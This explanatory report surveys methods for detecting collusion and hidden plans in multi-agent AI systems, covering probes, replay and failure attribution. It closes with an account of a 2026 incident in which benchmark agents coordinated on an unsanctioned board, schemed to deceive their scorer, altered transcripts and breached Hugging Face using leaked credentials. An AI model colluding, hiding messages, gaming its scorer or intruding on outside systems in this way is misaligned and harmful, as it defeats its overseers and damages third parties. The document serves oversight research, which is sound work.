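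Another explanation is goal drift, which *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) defines as a temporary subgoal coming to dominate the overall task. In one of the paper's examples, an agent looking for an actress finds her name in its first search, then searches three more times for the same film instead of moving on. In a multi-agent system, an agent may put its own role ahead of the overall goal. For example, a verifier may keep rejecting answers that are already good enough, which forces the other agents to revise them and can turn a success into a failure. Agent 3 might similarly choose the filing because an earlier instruction to keep the records tidy has displaced the aim of getting the most valuable work done.

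Each step can look reasonable whether a system is drifting or colluding. But drift doesn't require agreement between agents, and there is no reason for it to consistently benefit the same group. If agents 1 and 2 gain and agent 3 loses in run after run, even when they swap roles, collusion becomes a better explanation than drift or random error.

The control runs in Colosseum help make this distinction. Mistakes that the agents would make anyway should be about equally common with and without the private channel, so they cancel out on average. Choosing the pair at random prevents a difference in skill or role from looking like an effect of the channel. The judge's ratings add evidence from the messages. Drift is also less of a problem in these tasks because it usually develops over a long run, and each agent here makes its choices in a single stage.

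An extra channel also gives agents more to read and more chances to coordinate honestly, both of which could affect the result. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of secrecy from that of extra communication. A second control with a public extra channel would help separate them.

In a longer task, an observer could remind the agents of the overall goal. If the verifier then accepts the good answers, drift is the more likely explanation. If it doesn't, the reminder may have been a bad one. Shen and colleagues tested a supervising model that watches a system and steps in when the system seems to have drifted. The supervisor raised a five-role system's performance by 5.34 points after reinforcement learning, but lowered it without this training.

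### Linear probes

An observer who can record a model's activations can look for collusion there instead. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) does this with linear probes, which are small classifiers that compute a weighted sum of the activations.

To train one, they record activations from agents labelled as colluding or honest. They rescale each activation to have an average of zero and the same spread, then use logistic regression to find the weights that best separate the two groups. The weights, scaled to length 1, form a direction $d$. The score of agent $j$ is

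$$s_j = z_j \cdot d,$$

where $z_j$ is the agent's list of rescaled activations. If a model had only two activations and $d = (0.6, 0.8)$, an agent with $z = (2, 1)$ would score 2.0, and one with $z = (0.5, -0.25)$ would score 0.1. The first looks more like the colluders in the training data.

Real models have thousands of activations in each layer. Rose and colleagues record them in five layers near the middle of the model, at the last token of an agent's response. A score taken at that token reflects everything the agent has read and written so far, so it can't show which message or word raised suspicion.

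### From one agent's score to the group's

The observer wants to know whether any group of agents is colluding but usually doesn't know which group to suspect. Four agents can form 11 different groups of two or more, and ten agents can form 1,013. Rose and colleagues compare five ways of combining the probes' measurements.

| Method | What it computes for four agents |
|---|---|
| Peak Suspicion | The highest of the four scores |
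| Deception Split | The average of the two highest scores minus the average of the two lowest |
| Asymmetry Probe | A classifier's output, based on the variance, range and average of the scores and the Deception Split |
| Sorted Concatenation | A classifier's output, based on all the agents' activations placed in order of score |
| Activation Alignment | The average similarity between pairs of agents' activations, without using the scores |

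Suppose the scores are 2.0, 1.8, 0.1 and −0.1. Peak Suspicion gives 2.0 and Deception Split gives 1.9, so both would probably raise an alarm. If all four agents were honest but an unfamiliar kind of task pushed their scores up to 2.0, Peak Suspicion would still give 2.0, while Deception Split would give zero. However, Deception Split needs the expected number of colluders as an input, and it would also give zero if all four agents were colluding and had the same score.

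Rose and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, Peak Suspicion and Deception Split are both versions of the generalised likelihood-ratio test, a standard statistical method. Peak Suspicion is the version for a single member of the group having a raised score, and Deception Split is the version for a group of known size whose scores are all raised by the same amount. No test is known to be the most powerful for every group size and signal strength, so an observer would need to know something about the collusion in advance to choose the best one.

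### Detection under changed conditions

Rose and colleagues built NARCBench, a benchmark with three tiers. They train the probes on the first tier and use the other two to test whether the probes still work when conditions change.

- Core has 50 scenarios in which a committee of four agents chooses between two options. In one, a hospital's largest donor wants a particular patient to get a liver transplant, and two committee members have secret instructions to argue for that patient on medical grounds.
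- Transfer has six other kinds of work, including code review, stock analysis and news editing. In one of the code-review tasks, an agent submits code with a security flaw, and its partner writes a review that mentions only cosmetic problems.
- Stego is a blackjack game in which one agent counts cards and hides the count in ordinary table talk, and its partner uses it to decide how much to bet. The pair invents a new code for each of 20 games.

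Every scenario also has a version without collusion. In Core, the researchers kept only 36 of the collusion runs for training because the colluders sometimes ignored their instructions or showed no sign of coordination.

In areas of work that the probes had not been trained on, every method had an AUC of at least 0.91 on the Core tier, and most had 1.00. Results varied much more on the other tiers. Each entry below gives the AUC for Transfer, then for Stego.

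| Method | Qwen3-32B | Llama-3.1-70B | DeepSeek-R1-32B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak Suspicion | 0.84, 1.00 | 0.90, 1.00 | 0.84, 0.98 | 0.56, 0.74 |
| Deception Split | 0.88, 0.99 | 0.92, 0.99 | 0.69, 0.87 | 0.65, 0.40 |
| Asymmetry Probe | 0.87, 1.00 | 0.93, 1.00 | 0.86, 0.99 | 0.64, 0.65 |
| Sorted Concatenation | 0.82, 1.00 | 0.89, 1.00 | 0.75, 1.00 | 0.62, 0.77 |
| Activation Alignment | 0.48, 1.00 | 0.73, 1.00 | 0.58, 0.76 | 0.72, 0.99 |

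Activation Alignment is the best method for GPT-OSS-20B and the worst for the other three models. Results also depend on the task, even with the same method and model. On Qwen3-32B, Peak Suspicion perfectly separated colluding runs from honest ones in code review. When the agents had to build and deploy software, its AUC was only 0.32, which means it usually rated honest runs as more suspicious than colluding ones.

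Rose and colleagues emphasise that the best method for each model scored at least 0.99 on Stego. But an observer has to choose a method before knowing which works best, and the wrong choice for GPT-OSS-20B would have scored 0.40. The Stego results are still impressive for the other models, since monitors that read only the transcripts did poorly. Without examples, strong Claude models couldn't tell collusive games from the others. With examples from the probes' training data, Claude Sonnet detected 11 of the 20 collusive games.

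A detector can also have a high AUC but perform poorly at a low false-alarm rate. On Transfer, the best method for Llama-3.1-70B caught 38 per cent of collusion runs when limited to flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. At those rates, if one run in 1,000 were collusive, fewer than 4 in 100 flags would be correct. The rates themselves are uncertain because Transfer has only 36 honest runs, too few to measure a 1 per cent false-alarm rate.

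The results on Transfer got worse with eight agents instead of four. For Qwen3-32B, the best method had an AUC of 0.64 with two colluders and 0.74 with four, compared with 0.88 in the original set-up. On Stego, every method's AUC stayed close to 1.00.

Telling the agents that they were under evaluation lowered Deception Split's average AUC from 0.89 to 0.82. In a follow-up study cited by Rose and colleagues, Das and co-authors told the colluding agents about the monitoring. Probes trained on Core could still rank the runs fairly well, but at a fixed threshold they could miss far more of the collusion. An operator who never adjusts the alarm threshold may therefore be less safe than the AUC suggests.

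### Instructed and emergent collusion

The colluders in NARCBench have a different objective from the honest agents, but they have also read a secret instruction and taken part in a private conversation, either of which could affect their activations. The probe may therefore detect that an agent has a secret, whether or not the secret is harmful.

To keep the probe from relying on superficial cues, Rose and colleagues varied the wording of the instructions, gave some honest agents a forceful style, and used the same final request for every agent in a run. They also trained a probe to separate two random halves of the honest agents, and it could not. That check rules out some flaws in the procedure, but neither half had a secret instruction, so it can't show whether the original probe only detects that agents have a secret. A better control would give two honest agents a harmless secret, such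 as a colleague's surprise party, and let them discuss it privately.

A company that can record an agent's activations can usually read its instructions too. If the instructions tell the agent to collude, the company may not need a probe. Probes would be most useful when nobody told the agents to collude, but the evidence that they work in that case is weaker.

To test this, the researchers used a task in which two agents reviewed each other's work. A bug in the character limit prevented the agents from sending enough text for a proper check, but they sometimes approved the work anyway. The researchers labelled 229 of 480 rounds as collusive. Sorted Concatenation had an AUC of 0.73 and Activation Alignment 0.64, while the other three methods performed at chance.

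The labels may partly explain this. The researchers counted a round as collusive if at least one agent colluded, although their own definition requires a group of at least two. They also say it isn't clear whether the agents colluded deliberately or just showed poor judgement. Agents mentioned collusion in their written justifications or reflections in only 2 of the 229 rounds. This could mean that a transcript monitor would miss almost all of the collusion, or that there was little deliberate collusion to find.

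These probes require access to every agent's activations while it runs, and labelled examples of collusion from the same model. A company that runs open-weight models can get the activations, as can a provider that monitors its own models. But if a company rents agents from two providers, neither provider can apply the group methods to the whole system, and the company probably can't apply them at all.

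### Adding up evidence over several runs

One weak warning isn't enough to justify an accusation, but several might be. Rose and colleagues describe a way to combine them without raising the rate of false alarms, though they leave large-scale testing to future work. The observer starts with a total of $W_0 = 1$ and multiplies it by a number $e_t$ after each run:

$$W_t = W_{t-1}\,e_t.$$

If there is no collusion, the expected value of $e_t$ must be at most 1, whatever happened in earlier runs. The probability that the total ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is then at most $\alpha$. An observer who accepts a 1 per cent risk of a false alarm can therefore check after every run and raise the alarm when the total reaches 100.

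One way to get $e_t$ is from the p-value of the run's score, using

$$e(p) = \frac{1 - p + p\ln p}{p(\ln p)^2}.$$

A run with a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the total by about 4.5, so three such runs in a row bring it from 1 to 88, and a fourth takes it past 100. An unremarkable run with a p-value of 0.5 multiplies the total by 0.64. Rose and colleagues' recipe puts the suspicion score itself into the formula, which would turn high suspicion into weak evidence because the formula gives smaller values for larger inputs. An observer should first convert each score to a p-value by comparing it with scores from runs known to be honest.

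### Finding coalitions without labelled examples

*Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* (2026) looks for groups of agents whose internal states are linked. It argues that agents can behave alike for many reasons without being linked internally, and that groups can form internally before the system's overall behaviour changes. It uses a spectral method. Such methods generally put the strengths of the links into a matrix and use its eigenvectors to divide the agents into groups.

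Suppose the links within two pairs of agents have strength 0.9 and all other links have strength 0.1. (These numbers are invented too.) The matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.9 & 0.1 & 0.1 \\ 0.9 & 0 & 0.1 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.1 & 0 & 0.9 \\ 0.1 & 0.1 & 0.9 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its largest eigenvalue is 1.1, with eigenvector $(1, 1, 1, 1)$, which weights all the agents equally. The next largest is 0.7, with eigenvector $(1, 1, -1, -1)$, whose signs separate the agents into the two pairs.

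A method like this could in principle work without labelled cases of collusion, a major advantage over the probes. It would also find groups that nobody listed in advance. However, two agents may be strongly linked because an orchestrator assigned them to the same job, so the observer would still have to compare the groups with the official teams. The paper's test with a pretrained language model also used prompts that describe patterns of social interaction, which differs from recording several agents at work.

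### Identifying the objective

A positive result from any of these methods doesn't show what the hidden objective is. In the job example, agent 2's choice of the letter fits an agreement to earn more points, but it would also fit a plan to control what the supplier hears, and the coalition advantage is the same for both. The probes are even less specific, because Rose and colleagues trained them on many different objectives so that they would respond to what the cases have in common. A high probe score therefore can't distinguish a plot to buy the supplier from a plot to avoid work.

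As with a single agent, changing the circumstances can help distinguish the possible objectives. If an observer reran the system with filing worth 8 points instead of 1 to agent 2, an agent that wanted points for the pair should switch to filing, while one that wanted to control the correspondence should still take the letter.

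## Tracing an outcome back through the components

After an incident, a company may have a nearly complete transcript from every component and an outcome to explain, such as an offer to buy a supplier that no manager remembers approving. The difficulty is then the volume of material. An investigator can condense the transcripts and look for a common purpose, search them for the step that decided the outcome, or change something and rerun the system.

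### Summaries of summaries

Anthropic developed hierarchical summarisation to monitor how people used Claude to operate computers. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) gives the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. A single click looks the same whether the user is testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks.

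The method has two stages. A language model first condenses each interaction, which can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, into a few hundred tokens that cover the user's intent and any real-world outcomes. Hundreds of these summaries fit into one context window, so a model can then read them together (usually all those from one user) and write a report on the overall pattern and its potential harms. The report cites particular interactions so a person can check the originals. For a multi-agent system, an investigator could do the same with the transcripts of all the sub-agents that worked on one job.

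Anthropic gives the summariser a list of harms to look for but also tells it to flag anything else that is overtly harmful. The system flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the list didn't explicitly cover. Such an open-ended instruction could help an investigator find a hidden plan that nobody thought to list.

Anthropic's staff compared a sample of summaries with the originals and judged 96 per cent accurate enough and 98 per cent complete enough to assess harm. But if each summary had an independent 2 per cent chance of omitting something important, a set of 100 would have only a 13 per cent chance of omitting nothing important. The overall reports were harder to check because they contain more inference, so reviewers read the cited interactions and a random sample of others. The random sample matters because the model chose the citations.

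Little testing seems to have been published since then. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) tried the method on an agent running on Claude 4 Sonnet. Monitors were more successful with staged summaries than with the agent's chain of thought, and the gain was larger for the newer of two monitor models. The monitors only had to decide whether the agent was behaving maliciously, which is easier than identifying a plan.

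A summariser can't see the other transcripts, so it may drop the details that link them, such as the firm's name in the case of the two contract readers. "Reviewed a supply contract and listed its terms" is an accurate summary, and most reviewers would probably call it complete, but a reader couldn't infer the aim from two such summaries. Exact figures, times and file paths are just as easy to lose. A summary of intent may also repeat a cover story, such as the GTG-1002 attackers' claim to be testing defences.

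An investigator could have a program copy every name, time and file path into a separate index before the summarising starts. The investigator could also keep part of the record in full. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) divides a long log into segments and has a model read one segment in detail alongside summaries of the rest, to find the step at which a task went wrong.

### Naming the agent and the step

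Failure attribution means identifying the agent and the step responsible for a failed task. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) introduced the first benchmark for it, Who&When, which contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems that were trying to answer real-world questions. An algorithm assembled all of these systems except Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents.

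Zhang and colleagues call a mistake decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. Write $Z(\tau) = 1$ if run $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let $\tau^{(i,t)}$ be the run that would have followed if agent $i$ had acted correctly at step $t$. The mistake is decisive if

$$Z(\tau) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0.$$

If a run has several decisive mistakes, the earliest one counts. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the runs, mainly by reading logs and checking the websites the agents had visited. They were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their initial labels and settled these by discussion.

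The researchers then had GPT-4o find the mistakes with three reading strategies:

- All at once: the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
- Step by step: it reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake.
- Binary search: it decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this with that half until one step is left.

These are average accuracies over both kinds of system, with and without the correct answer to the original question.

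| Strategy | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| All at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% |

Reading the whole log helped the model compare the agents but made it harder to pick out one step. Even the best of the three strategies for finding the step was only slightly better than guessing, and on logs of 93 to 130 steps all three had close to zero accuracy.

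Part of the problem was that the Who&When logs contain what the agents wrote but not what they received. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this makes reliable attribution impossible in at least 21 per cent of the runs. On the paper's own benchmark of 220 failures, a model found the correct step 30 per cent of the time with full records, and 17 per cent of the time without the inputs and the description of the system. Its accuracy in identifying the correct agent fell less, from 66 to 54 per cent. A company that wants to trace outcomes later should therefore save the instructions each agent received as well as its output.

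By October 2026, the best results were much higher. Deng and colleagues' program maps which earlier steps each step drew information from, then traces each suspicious step back to its sources and forward to its effects. With the model GLM-5.2, it identified the correct agent in 72.3 per cent of Who&When runs and the correct step in 52.7 per cent. The best of the three 2025 strategies found the correct step in 31.5 per cent with the same model, so newer models seem to account for only part of the improvement. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports similar figures, 72.3 per cent for agents and 50.0 per cent for steps, using a method that first filters out irrelevant detail, so discarding material can evidently help if the right material remains.

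*ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a small network on the internal activations of a separate model as that model reads the log. The network found the correct step in 45.4 per cent of the runs by algorithm-assembled systems and 33.3 per cent of those by Magentic-One. On Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark, it reached 91.4 per cent after training on other runs from that benchmark.

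The last figure is probably a poor guide to real incidents. Who&When Pro inserts one known error into each run, which may be easier to spot than one that arose naturally. Random guessing also finds 25.7 per cent of the inserted errors, compared with 5.7 per cent of the Magentic-One errors. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) proposes comparing every method with rules that ignore the contents of the run, such as always choosing the last step, because errors in some benchmarks tend to be in the same place.

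Careful investigators can also blame different steps because they define responsibility differently. Suppose a research agent invents a fact and a verifier fails to catch it. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the research agent is responsible because its mistake came first. Chen and colleagues would blame the verifier, because the system could still have recovered up to that point. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a failure can have several plausible causes, and that benchmarks shouldn't assume a single correct answer.

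### From a decisive step to a plan

Finding the step where a run went wrong doesn't necessarily explain the error. On 300 runs from Who&When Pro, Deng and colleagues' program identified the correct step 80.3 per cent of the time but the correct kind of error only 41.0 per cent. Even a full explanation of an error may reveal little about the plan. In one Who&When run, the agents had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. At step 16, an agent overlooked *Demon Slayer*, so the answer was five instead of six. This fully explains the wrong answer, but an observer couldn't learn from it why anyone wanted the count.

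These methods also start from a failure, but a hidden plan may have worked. An investigator can instead treat the unwanted outcome as the failure and look for the earliest step that, if changed, could have prevented it. For the offer to buy the supplier, that step might be the orchestrator's request for the accounts. But the request would be decisive whether the orchestrator had planned the purchase from the start or only after reading the accounts. To tell these apart, the investigator would need evidence from before the request, such as an early copy of the orchestrator's plan.

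A plan with a backup may contain no decisive step at all, because preventing any one step leaves another way to reach the outcome.

### Replaying the run with a change

In counterfactual replay, an investigator restores the system to a point in the recorded run, changes one component's output, reruns the rest and compares the outcomes. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that any claim that an agent acted because of something in its history needs this kind of evidence, because someone who only reads a transcript can't distinguish a cause from something that happened alongside it.

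In one benchmark of attacks on agents, the malicious content came from an online service's response in 84.9 per cent of the successful attacks. This figure may reflect only the benchmark's design, because 84.6 per cent of all the test cases delivered the attack that way. It therefore may not show that such responses are especially dangerous.

Suppose the finance agent reports that the supplier is nearly out of cash. The contracts agent reports the same thing because it found a lender's warning letter among the contracts. The orchestrator makes an offer if it receives either report. The investigator replaces one or both reports with neutral text of similar length and reruns the system.

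| Finance agent's report | Contracts agent's report | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | Offer |
| Neutral | Original | Offer |
| Original | Neutral | Offer |
| Neutral | Neutral | No offer |

The two reports are redundant, so an investigator who changed one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. Their effect appears only when both are removed.

Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI*, therefore look for all the smallest sets of messages whose replacement changes the outcome. In this case there is one set with two members:

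$$\{\{\text{finance}, \text{contracts}\}\}.$$

If the orchestrator had needed both reports before making an offer, replacing either would have stopped it, and the result would be two sets with one member each:

$$\{\{\text{finance}\}, \{\text{contracts}\}\}.$$

Li and colleagues tested this on 24 small arithmetic problems with four agents. In eight of the problems, two messages each contained an error that was enough to make the answer wrong. Neither replaying one message at a time nor a language model that only read the log identified any of these eight cases correctly. Their method identified all eight, but it had the correct version of every message to substitute, which an investigator often won't have.

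Another approach divides the credit between the components. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses the Shapley value, which is a component's average contribution over every order in which the components could be added. The finance report contributes 1 if it comes first, because it brings about the offer, and 0 if it comes second, because the offer is already certain, so its value is one half. The contracts report also gets one half. Both reports would get the same values in the system that needs both of them. The Shapley value therefore shows that the reports share responsibility, but an investigator needs the list of sets to tell whether the plan had a backup.

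### The number of combinations

A system with $n$ components has $2^n$ subsets that an investigator could change, including the empty one. Four components have 16 subsets, ten have 1,024, and twenty have more than a million. At ten minutes per run, testing every subset of twenty components one after another would take about 20 years.

Testing only single components and pairs would take 211 runs (including one with no change), or about 35 hours. Li and colleagues save more time by using a graph of which messages fed into which. They skip messages that could not have reached the outcome, and they test a pair only if its messages come from different agents, neither influenced the other, and both feed into a later step. In a larger set of simulated cases, this reduced the average number of replays from 56.3 to 25.3 without losing accuracy.

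The saving depends on a complete graph. When the researchers hid 10 per cent of the links, their method found exactly the right sets in only 55 per cent of cases, down from all of them. An unsanctioned message board would create such gaps. Testing agents in pairs would also miss a plan in which any one of three agents could supply the same result.

As a quick precaution, the investigator can replace all the suspicious outputs at once. If the offer still goes ahead, the system probably didn't need any of them. If it doesn't, the investigator can restore them in groups to find which ones matter. This shortcut assumes that replacing more outputs never makes the offer more likely.

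### Randomness between runs

A language model can respond differently to the same input, even at temperature zero, the setting that is supposed to make it always choose the most likely next token. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) took 536 failed runs on web tasks and reran the tasks from the start at temperature zero. The same failure recurred 68 per cent of the time. Of 162 reruns of initially successful runs, 85 failed.

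If an outcome recurs in only 68 per cent of replays when nothing has changed, a single replay without the offer is weak evidence that the changed report mattered. Three such replays in a row would happen by chance about 3 per cent of the time. The investigator also needs repeated runs of the unchanged system for comparison. Ten runs for each of the 211 combinations would take about two weeks.

Luan and colleagues' system, SymTrace, reduces the randomness by replaying the recorded model and tool responses to the agents up to a chosen step, then running the rest live. This raised the recurrence rate to 81 per cent. The advantage was larger when SymTrace could reuse more of the original run, but it usually reused only two or three recorded events.

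Comparing outcomes alone can also mislead. In one task, agents had to work out how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years. The original run failed because they couldn't find the weather records. In a rerun, the agents gave the accepted answer, 30 per cent, but they still didn't have the records and relied on general historical patterns. An investigator who saw only the two answers might think the rerun had fixed the problem.

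Shah also points out that when an investigator has the model redo one step, every later step reruns too, so an irrelevant early step can seem important just because a later decision turned out differently. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which redoing it still has a statistically clear effect on the outcome. The tests of this rule used small artificial models with known causes, so its accuracy on real agents is uncertain. Another limitation is that the rule finds the last point at which the system could have changed course, which may come long after the plan formed.

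### When the replayed system responds differently

Some of the differences come from outside the system. In one of Luan and colleagues' replays, Wikipedia's servers had received too many requests and rejected one they had originally answered. Some actions can't be repeated at all. For example, a supplier can't receive the manufacturer's first letter twice. An investigator has to simulate the responses to such actions, and the simulated supplier may not react as the real one did. For this reason, Shah's method doesn't cover real tools with side effects.

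The saved state may also be incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored 24 saved states of a simulated environment in which tools failed at random. They used a fixed program instead of a language model, so any difference had to come from the environment. The restored runs diverged from the original in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20 per cent of the time. The saved states omitted the current position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which calls failed. Five copies restored from the same state always agreed, so comparing copies would not have revealed the problem. Saving the position removed every difference. The final scores matched the original run's even without this fix, so the omission matters more for tracing the steps that led to an outcome than for reproducing the outcome.

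A change can also create a situation that would never have occurred. Suppose the investigator replaces the finance agent's report with a neutral one but leaves the accounts in a shared folder. The orchestrator may open the accounts, notice that they contradict the report and start an inquiry that was not part of the original run. To find out what would have happened if the supplier had been financially healthy, the investigator would have to change the accounts too and restart the run from a point before the finance agent read them.

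Finally, the other components may compensate for the change. If the orchestrator receives no useful report on the supplier's finances, it might launch another agent to get one, and the offer then goes ahead even though the original report was important. This makes causes harder to find, but it can be good evidence about the overall objective. A system that finds a new way to make the offer whenever someone blocks the old one is probably trying to buy the supplier. However, the orchestrator might routinely replace any missing report, so the investigator should also remove a report unrelated to any purchase and see whether the orchestrator makes the same effort to replace it.

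## How investigators reconstructed the plan behind the Hugging Face attack

The investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is probably the most detailed public attempt so far to work out what a large group of AI agents was trying to do. METR carried it out with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The investigators had most of the agents' transcripts, including raw chains of thought, and pieced the plan together from what the agents had read, thought and written. They couldn't rerun the attack with one agent's output changed, because OpenAI had shut down the model that drove most of it.

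### The attack

According to METR, the agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that gives each agent a program with a known vulnerability. The agent must exploit it to obtain a "flag", a piece of data that proves it broke in. Some of the tasks are unintentionally impossible because the vulnerability doesn't lead to the flag. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, some with budgets large enough to run for days. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model and about 5 per cent on GPT-5.6 Sol.

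OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they all installed software from the same internal repository, and some noticed traces of other agents there. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task posted a request for help in the repository. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this unsanctioned message board.

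Within hours, the agents had found a way to work out the flag for any task. They believed the automated scorer would reject a flag obtained this way, so they started several large projects to deceive it. On 10 July, one agent found working credentials for Hugging Face accounts on the public internet, and early the next morning it extracted data from one of the company's servers. Hundreds of agents then left their other work to join in. The share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent, and about 700 took part in all. Around 01:30 on 12 July, many agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped running at the same moment, and METR doesn't know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

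### What each company could see

Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported the company's view that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the entire intrusion. Willison (2026) notes that Hugging Face did not yet know which language model was behind it.

OpenAI had evidence of its own but hadn't connected it with the breach. Its technical report on the incident, published on 26 August, describes several early signs. On 27 June, staff traced unusual network activity to ExploitGym agents that were using the repository as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. An alert on 19 July about activity in OpenAI's own systems didn't indicate a link with Hugging Face. The next day, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another company.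 Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of its breach, and that it had found the same storage account. Neither company had identified the attacker from its own records, but they soon did so by comparing them.

In its first account, published on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that the models had broken in to get test solutions from Hugging Face's database, and that all the evidence pointed to a narrow focus on solving ExploitGym. According to OpenAI, the models had inferred that Hugging Face potentially hosted the solutions. Fortune (2026) reported the same day that they had "correctly surmised" that the solutions were there, which presented the models' guess as fact.

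On 27 July, Hugging Face published a technical timeline based on different evidence. skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes the company as saying that it recovered about 17,600 actions, in some 6,280 clusters, from logs on a code sandbox. The busiest day by far was 11 July, with 7,677 actions, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. METR's message counts peak on the same day, which is reassuring because Hugging Face counted actions rather than messages.

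The timeline revealed less about who was acting and why. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) quotes a summary that uses the singular "the agent" and describes the whole intrusion as an attempt to cheat the evaluation. Hundreds of agents working through the same sandbox probably look much like one very fast agent. Hugging Face's guess about the motive was quite good, given that it had no access to the message board or the chains of thought.

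### Tracing messages to their writers and readers

The investigators were two METR staff members and Redwood's chief scientist, who spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1.2 million entries from the message board, most of them fragments of files. The entries came to some 63,000 messages and 6,000 files. They also had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. This was too much to read in six days, so they had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis, using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI.

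The messages were hard to understand on their own. The first was a request for an idea about a bug with "no consumer", which makes little sense to anyone who doesn't know the task. METR therefore had Sol go through each transcript in sections and pick out the five most important messages the agent had written and the ten most important it had read, with a note on what each meant in context. The investigators could then match messages written with messages read to connect the author of an idea with the agents that acted on it.

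This produced about 110,000 seemingly distinct messages. That count is too high because some were duplicates and others were posts that an agent had tried and failed to make. METR used the collection to estimate how activity was divided between projects. A second model sorted the messages into 56 kinds of work, but it couldn't reliably distinguish direct attempts to trick the scorer from attempts to alter transcripts, so METR combined the two in its charts.

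To work out who had influenced whom, the investigators also needed to know when each action happened. The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. Agents sometimes saw the real time, for example by asking the computer for the date, and METR estimated the times in between. If an agent saw the clock at 10:00 and again at 10:20, with nine steps between, the fifth step would get an estimated time of 10:10. This assumes that every step takes equally long, but one slow step might have taken most of the 20 minutes.

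METR tested the method by hiding known times and estimating them from their neighbours. Over about 139,000 cases, the median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8 per cent of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst was off by about nine hours. The test somewhat overstates the method's accuracy because known times tend to cluster, which makes them easier to estimate. Errors of a few minutes hardly affect the overall sequence, but they can change who appears to have had an idea first. For instance, three agents seem to have altered their transcripts before the agent whose technique the others adopted, but METR can't rule out that the estimated times are wrong.

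The investigators then ran twelve classifier sweeps. In each, Sol searched every transcript for one kind of behaviour, such as taking part in the attack, communicating elsewhere, deceiving people or altering a transcript, and rated each example from 1 to 5. Other agents read the highest-rated examples and a random sample of the rest, and wrote up their findings. The figure of about 700 attackers comes from one sweep. Another showed that between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none tried to.

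METR had little time to use the results of the sweeps on joint projects and on team structure, the two most relevant to the overall plan. Its account of how the agents organised themselves therefore relies more on tracing particular projects than on surveying them all systematically.

### Estimating what was missing

To check how complete the transcripts were, the investigators randomly sampled 100 messages from 7 to 13 July and had an analysis agent search the transcripts for the action that produced each one. It found the exact action for 93 messages. For six more, it identified the agent responsible but not the action, usually because part of the transcript was missing. It could not trace the remaining message to any agent.

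METR concludes that the agents in its transcripts account for well over 95 per cent of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts record slightly over 90 per cent of it. These estimates seem fair, though a sample of 100 messages leaves some room for error. If those agents had written only 95 per cent of all messages, they would still have written at least 99 of the 100 in about 4 per cent of samples. The transcripts could plausibly record the writing of anywhere from 86 to 97 per cent of all messages.

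The check also covers only the main board. OpenAI estimates that at least 95 per cent of the unsanctioned communication through the repository took place there, and METR also found agents sharing files through outside services. OpenAI assembled most of the transcripts by searching for the board's address, so it would probably have missed any agent that helped with the attack without using the board.

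### How the conclusions changed

METR wrote a draft after each visit, and its published timeline shows how much the conclusions depended on the data.

| Visit | Transcripts | What the investigators could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | Nothing with confidence |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | How agents reasoned about ethics and what kinds of messages they sent, but not how sophisticated their coordination was |
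| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | Who wrote and read which messages, what the main projects were and in what order they developed |

The 285 transcripts held an estimated 30 per cent of the activity, though they contained so much evidence about the attack that an investigator could easily have taken them for most of it. In August, METR tried to trace 100 messages to their authors. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and METR found the authors of only three of those. OpenAI searched more carefully and found the authors of six of the 15. It then checked about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and traced a quarter of them, which led to the estimate of roughly 30 per cent.

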